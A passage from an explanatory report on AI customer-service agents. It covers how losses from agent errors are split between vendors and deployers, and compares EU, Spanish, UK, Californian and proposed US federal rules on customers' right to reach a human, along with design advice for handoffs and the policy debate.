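| What went wrong | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who pays under the standard terms |
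|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base contained the wrong rule | Deployer | Deployer |
| The agent had the right rule and contradicted it | Vendor or model supplier | Deployer |
| The deployer set no trigger for the case | Deployer | Deployer |
| The deployer set a trigger and it did not fire | Vendor | Deployer |

Vendors have a reasonable defence of the standard terms. A single $600 mistake equals the fees from about 600 conversations, so a vendor that covered such losses would have to charge far more, and it can't tell in advance which clients sell $600 bookings and which sell $5 items. Full cover would also make deployers careless about their documents. These objections count against full cover, but they are weaker against a limited payment for each proven software error, such as $50, which would still be about 50 times the fee for one conversation.

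Without such a clause, the vendor's main reason to prevent errors is the risk of losing business. That incentive works best when buyers can compare agents, but Intercom's terms forbid deployers from publishing information about the service's performance, and the liability cap doesn't apply if they break that rule.

Dividing the loss also requires evidence of what caused it. Besides the transcript and the agent's instructions, the deployer needs the documents the agent retrieved, the triggers in force at the time and the log of its actions. The hotel could then show whether the correct cancellation rule was in the agent's instructions or retrieved documents when it promised the refund.

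## When does the law require a human to be available?

Customers have no general right to reach a person in the EU, the UK or the United States, but narrower rights exist. Since June 2026, people in the EU who buy financial services at a distance have been able to ask for a person. Spain's law applies in full from 28 December 2026 and California's from 1 January 2027. Other rules only require firms to disclose that an agent is software or to have a person review certain decisions.

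| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it binds | What the customer can get, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive on distance financial contracts | Law since 19 June 2026, through national laws | Firms selling financial services at a distance | A person, mainly before signing; no time limit | Set by each country |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Law; firms must comply by 28 December | Basic services of any size, and large firms | A person at any point; three minutes for 95% of requests | Fines under general consumer law |
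| EU AI Act | Disclosure duty in force since 2 August 2026 | Whoever supplies the agent under its own name | Notice that it is AI, at first contact | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Law | Firms that make significant decisions by software alone | Review by a person; usually a month to respond | €20 million (£17.5 million in the UK) or 4% of turnover |
| California, AB 1609 | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Firms with revenue above $500 million | A person in 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |
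| US Senate bill S. 2495 | Proposal | Any business | A person in the United States, immediately | Federal Trade Commission penalties |

### Europe

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make online or by phone. According to a European Parliament summary, if the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a person to help them understand how the contract would affect their finances. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* notes that this right applies before the consumer enters the contract and, if justifiable, afterwards. A customer locked out of an account a year later might therefore have to justify asking for a person.

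Countries had to pass national versions by December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). More specific financial laws take precedence where they exist. For example, the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets people ask for a human to review an automated assessment of whether they can afford a loan.

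Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) is much broader. It covers suppliers of water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services, whatever their size. It also covers other firms selling to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 workers, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. It applies even if a firm outsources its support or runs it from abroad. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and firms have 12 months from then to adapt (KPMG, 2026).

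In Spain, an AI agent may answer first, but it cannot be the only channel. The customer must be able to ask for a person at any time from the start of the conversation. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, and if none is free within three minutes, the firm may call back the same working day. The firm must not cut anyone off because the wait is long.

The time limit is ambiguous. Firms must ensure that 95% of requests for a person get an answer "on average" in under three minutes, which could mean that 95 in 100 customers wait less than three minutes or that the average wait is below three minutes. In the earlier example of a call centre that receives 120 handed-over calls an hour, the first reading requires 16 staff and the second 14. A cautious firm would plan for the first reading until a regulator or court settles the question.

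Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The new rules for Spanish banks require service from a person but only require banks to answer calls as soon as their resources allow, so it is unclear whether the three-minute limit applies to them. The law uses the penalties in Spain's general consumer law, which allows fines of up to €100,000 for serious infringements and more for the most serious ones. Firms must prove that they complied.

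The EU's AI Act does not give anyone a right to speak to a person. Article 50 requires the supplier of an AI system, usually the vendor, to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A deployer that builds an agent and runs it under its own name has the same duty. A deployer that analyses callers' voices to detect anger, a common handoff trigger, must also tell them it does so. This rule does not cover detecting anger from typed words, because the act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data.

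Data-protection law gives customers a right to human involvement only in certain decisions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm generally may not use software alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a customer. Refusing a loan or cancelling an insurance policy probably counts as such a decision, while giving a delivery date does not. A firm may automate these decisions when a contract requires them or the customer has explicitly agreed, but the customer can then contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The review can happen by email weeks later, so this rule does not require anyone to be available during the conversation.

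The UK loosened its rules on fully automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Firms may now let software alone make most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them challenge the decision and have a person review it. The UK has no general right to a human in customer service. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to provide support that meets customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers, without unreasonable barriers. A bank whose AI agent kept bereaved customers away from staff would have trouble meeting that standard, but the rule sets no maximum waiting time.

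### The United States

California has the first American law of its kind. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text the governor signed on 28 September. The law covers firms with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue, and customers whose account address is in California. During its regular business hours, a firm must give these customers a simple way to ask for a person. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once they have reached someone, no hold should last more than 15 minutes, and their total waiting time should not exceed an hour.

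A firm could apparently comply by offering every customer an appointment for the next business day, even one reporting a stolen card. The law also excuses firms that cannot comply because of an IT or telecoms outage, when the most customers may need a person. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

The law exempts hospitals, credit-reporting agencies, and telecoms and water companies that comply with their own service rules. It also exempts services that have a free version. Drive-thru orders may also fall outside the law, because drivers often have no account and so no account address.

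Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The text does not define what counts as one violation, so a firm that fails 1,000 customers could owe almost $10 million if each customer counts separately, but at most $5,000 if the failure counts once. Firms also have a "good faith" defence if they follow commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

Other states have done less. Maine and Utah have laws about disclosing that a chatbot is a machine, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB3653*, would require businesses to offer a human representative at the start of an automated call or text conversation during their hours of operation.

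The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). A business using AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each conversation and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a person in the United States. Unlike California's law, the bill sets no minimum firm size for these duties and does not limit them to business hours, so a one-person web shop with a chatbot would seemingly need someone available at all hours. Senators introduced the bill on 29 July 2025 and sent it to the commerce committee (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 a California committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

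Federal guidance is weak as well. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, published a report on banks' use of chatbots, summarised in Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023). The report warned that a bank can break existing law if its chatbot keeps customers from human help, for instance when the chatbot fails to recognise that a customer is disputing a transaction. It created no new duties, and the CFPB's website now labels the announcement as archived and possibly outdated. The bureau also withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, so it will probably issue little new guidance.

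Existing laws still apply when an AI agent handles the customer. A US bank generally has to investigate an unauthorised electronic transfer within ten business days of learning about it, and a customer who has reported one to the bank's AI agent has a good argument that the bank knows. A payment dispute should therefore trigger a handoff, or at least open a case that a person will review.

### Building the rules into an agent

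A deployer that serves several places can build one design around the strictest rule on each point. Spanish law requires a way to reach a person from the start of the conversation and throughout it. California's law accepts commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A button is the safest option in a chat, but typing "can I talk to someone?" should have the same result.

Some deployers make customers try the agent several times before it will transfer them to a person. This would break the Spanish law, and also California's if the delay exceeds 15 minutes and the firm offers no appointment. Both time limits start when the customer asks for a person. If an agent spends two minutes collecting details before it puts the customer in the queue, a Spanish firm has one minute left to connect them. The agent can ask the same questions while the customer is in the queue.

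A booked callback counts as compliance in California, but it does not replace the first conversation with a person in Spain, where the law defines personal service as a reply in real time. A firm that relies on callbacks during an outage therefore needs a separate plan for its Spanish customers.

The hours when staff must be available may be the most expensive requirement. Spain ties customer-service hours to business hours, which for an online firm are the hours when customers can buy. A web shop that takes orders at 3 a.m. apparently needs a person available then. Providers of continuous basic services, such as electricity, must take reports of interruptions around the clock. California requires staff to be available only during the firm's normal customer-service hours. Its definition of those hours includes ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. Outside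 those hours, the agent should tell customers when staff will be back and offer to book a time.

Spain also requires a reference number for each complaint and for any question the firm can't answer immediately. A customer can ask for a receipt showing the content, date and time. If the customer consents, the firm must record a phone call and keep the recording or transcript at least until it gives its decision. The firm must measure its service every year, pay for an outside audit, and publish the results. The auditor checks that no measurement is off by more than 5%.

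California does not require any of these records, but a firm would need some of them to show good faith. A useful log would contain:

- when the customer asked, and in what words
- when a person answered, or when the customer gave up
- any appointment the firm offered, and whether staff kept it

A log of requests for a human includes only those the software recognised. If the speech recogniser garbles "can I speak to someone", the firm records no request and overstates its compliance. The firm can estimate how often this happens by having people listen to a sample of calls that never reached staff.

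PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are responding by building the handoff into their AI service products. But a vendor can supply only the button and the queue, so the deployer still has to provide someone to answer.

### Should every customer have a right to a person?

Supporters of a general right to a human argue that firms have too little reason to let customers out of a failing chatbot conversation. A firm saves money when a customer gives up on a refund, and competition does little to help customers who cannot easily switch, such as those of a water supplier. In a bill analysis, a California Assembly committee describes "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, and says it can be especially harmful to people with urgent or sensitive problems, such as disputed debts or healthcare.

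Surveys show that many customers want to talk to a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of Americans called automated phone systems frustrating. In another survey, of 594 consumers, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The second survey comes from a company whose representative was writing an article against chatbots, and both surveys measure preferences rather than which option solves more problems.

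The second survey also suggests that California's 15-minute limit is too long. Of the 81%, only 28% (about 23% of everyone surveyed) would wait more than five minutes, so many customers would hang up long before the limit expired. Spain's three-minute limit is closer to what people say they will accept.

Opponents object mainly to cost and rigidity. The early version of California's bill required a person to be available within five minutes, which the Reason Foundation criticized as too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained in a letter for a business coalition that the bill applied to unpaid services and required staff to be available from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., possibly in each customer's own time zone. Lawmakers accepted much of this, raising the limit to 15 minutes, letting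 firms keep their own hours and excluding services with a free version. The objections were mostly about details, and the changes suggest that a right to reach a person can be made affordable for very large firms.

Longer queues are a more serious problem. If an easy exit raised the share of calls reaching staff from 20% to 30% in the earlier example, the firm would need 23 people on duty instead of 16. Without the extra staff, customers with urgent problems would wait behind people whose questions the agent could have answered. A uniform time limit doesn't put urgent calls first. Spain's law helps some of these customers by giving older and disabled callers priority on the phone, but it gives no priority to someone reporting fraud.

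Fixed rules can also lead firms to offer less. California's law does not require a firm to offer phone support if it had none on 1 January 2027. The June draft used 1 January 2026, which had already passed. The later date gives firms time to close their phone lines after the signing, as long as customers can still reach a person promptly some other way. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that industry analysts expect the Senate bill to create more problems than it solves, though many of these analysts work with the firms it would regulate.

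Some opponents might add that an agent often does better than a person, but the evidence is mixed. The chats that Taobao's agent finished alone were quicker but earned lower ratings. A right to ask for a person still lets customers use the agent, so the argument is stronger against rules that would send every case of a certain kind to staff, whether or not the customer wants that.

The case for a right to a human on request is good for essential services, where customers have little choice, and for large firms, which can easily absorb the cost. It is weaker for small firms, which might drop live support altogether if they had to staff it at all hours. Nobody has measured how such a right affects waiting times or whether problems get solved, because the Spanish and Californian deadlines have not yet passed. Spain's annual audits could provide the first evidence on waiting times, but firms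 will also need to track repeat contacts to show whether they solved customers' problems.

A right that applies only when the customer asks for a human also does not help people who do not know that anything is wrong, like many of the simulated callers in the electricity-company test.
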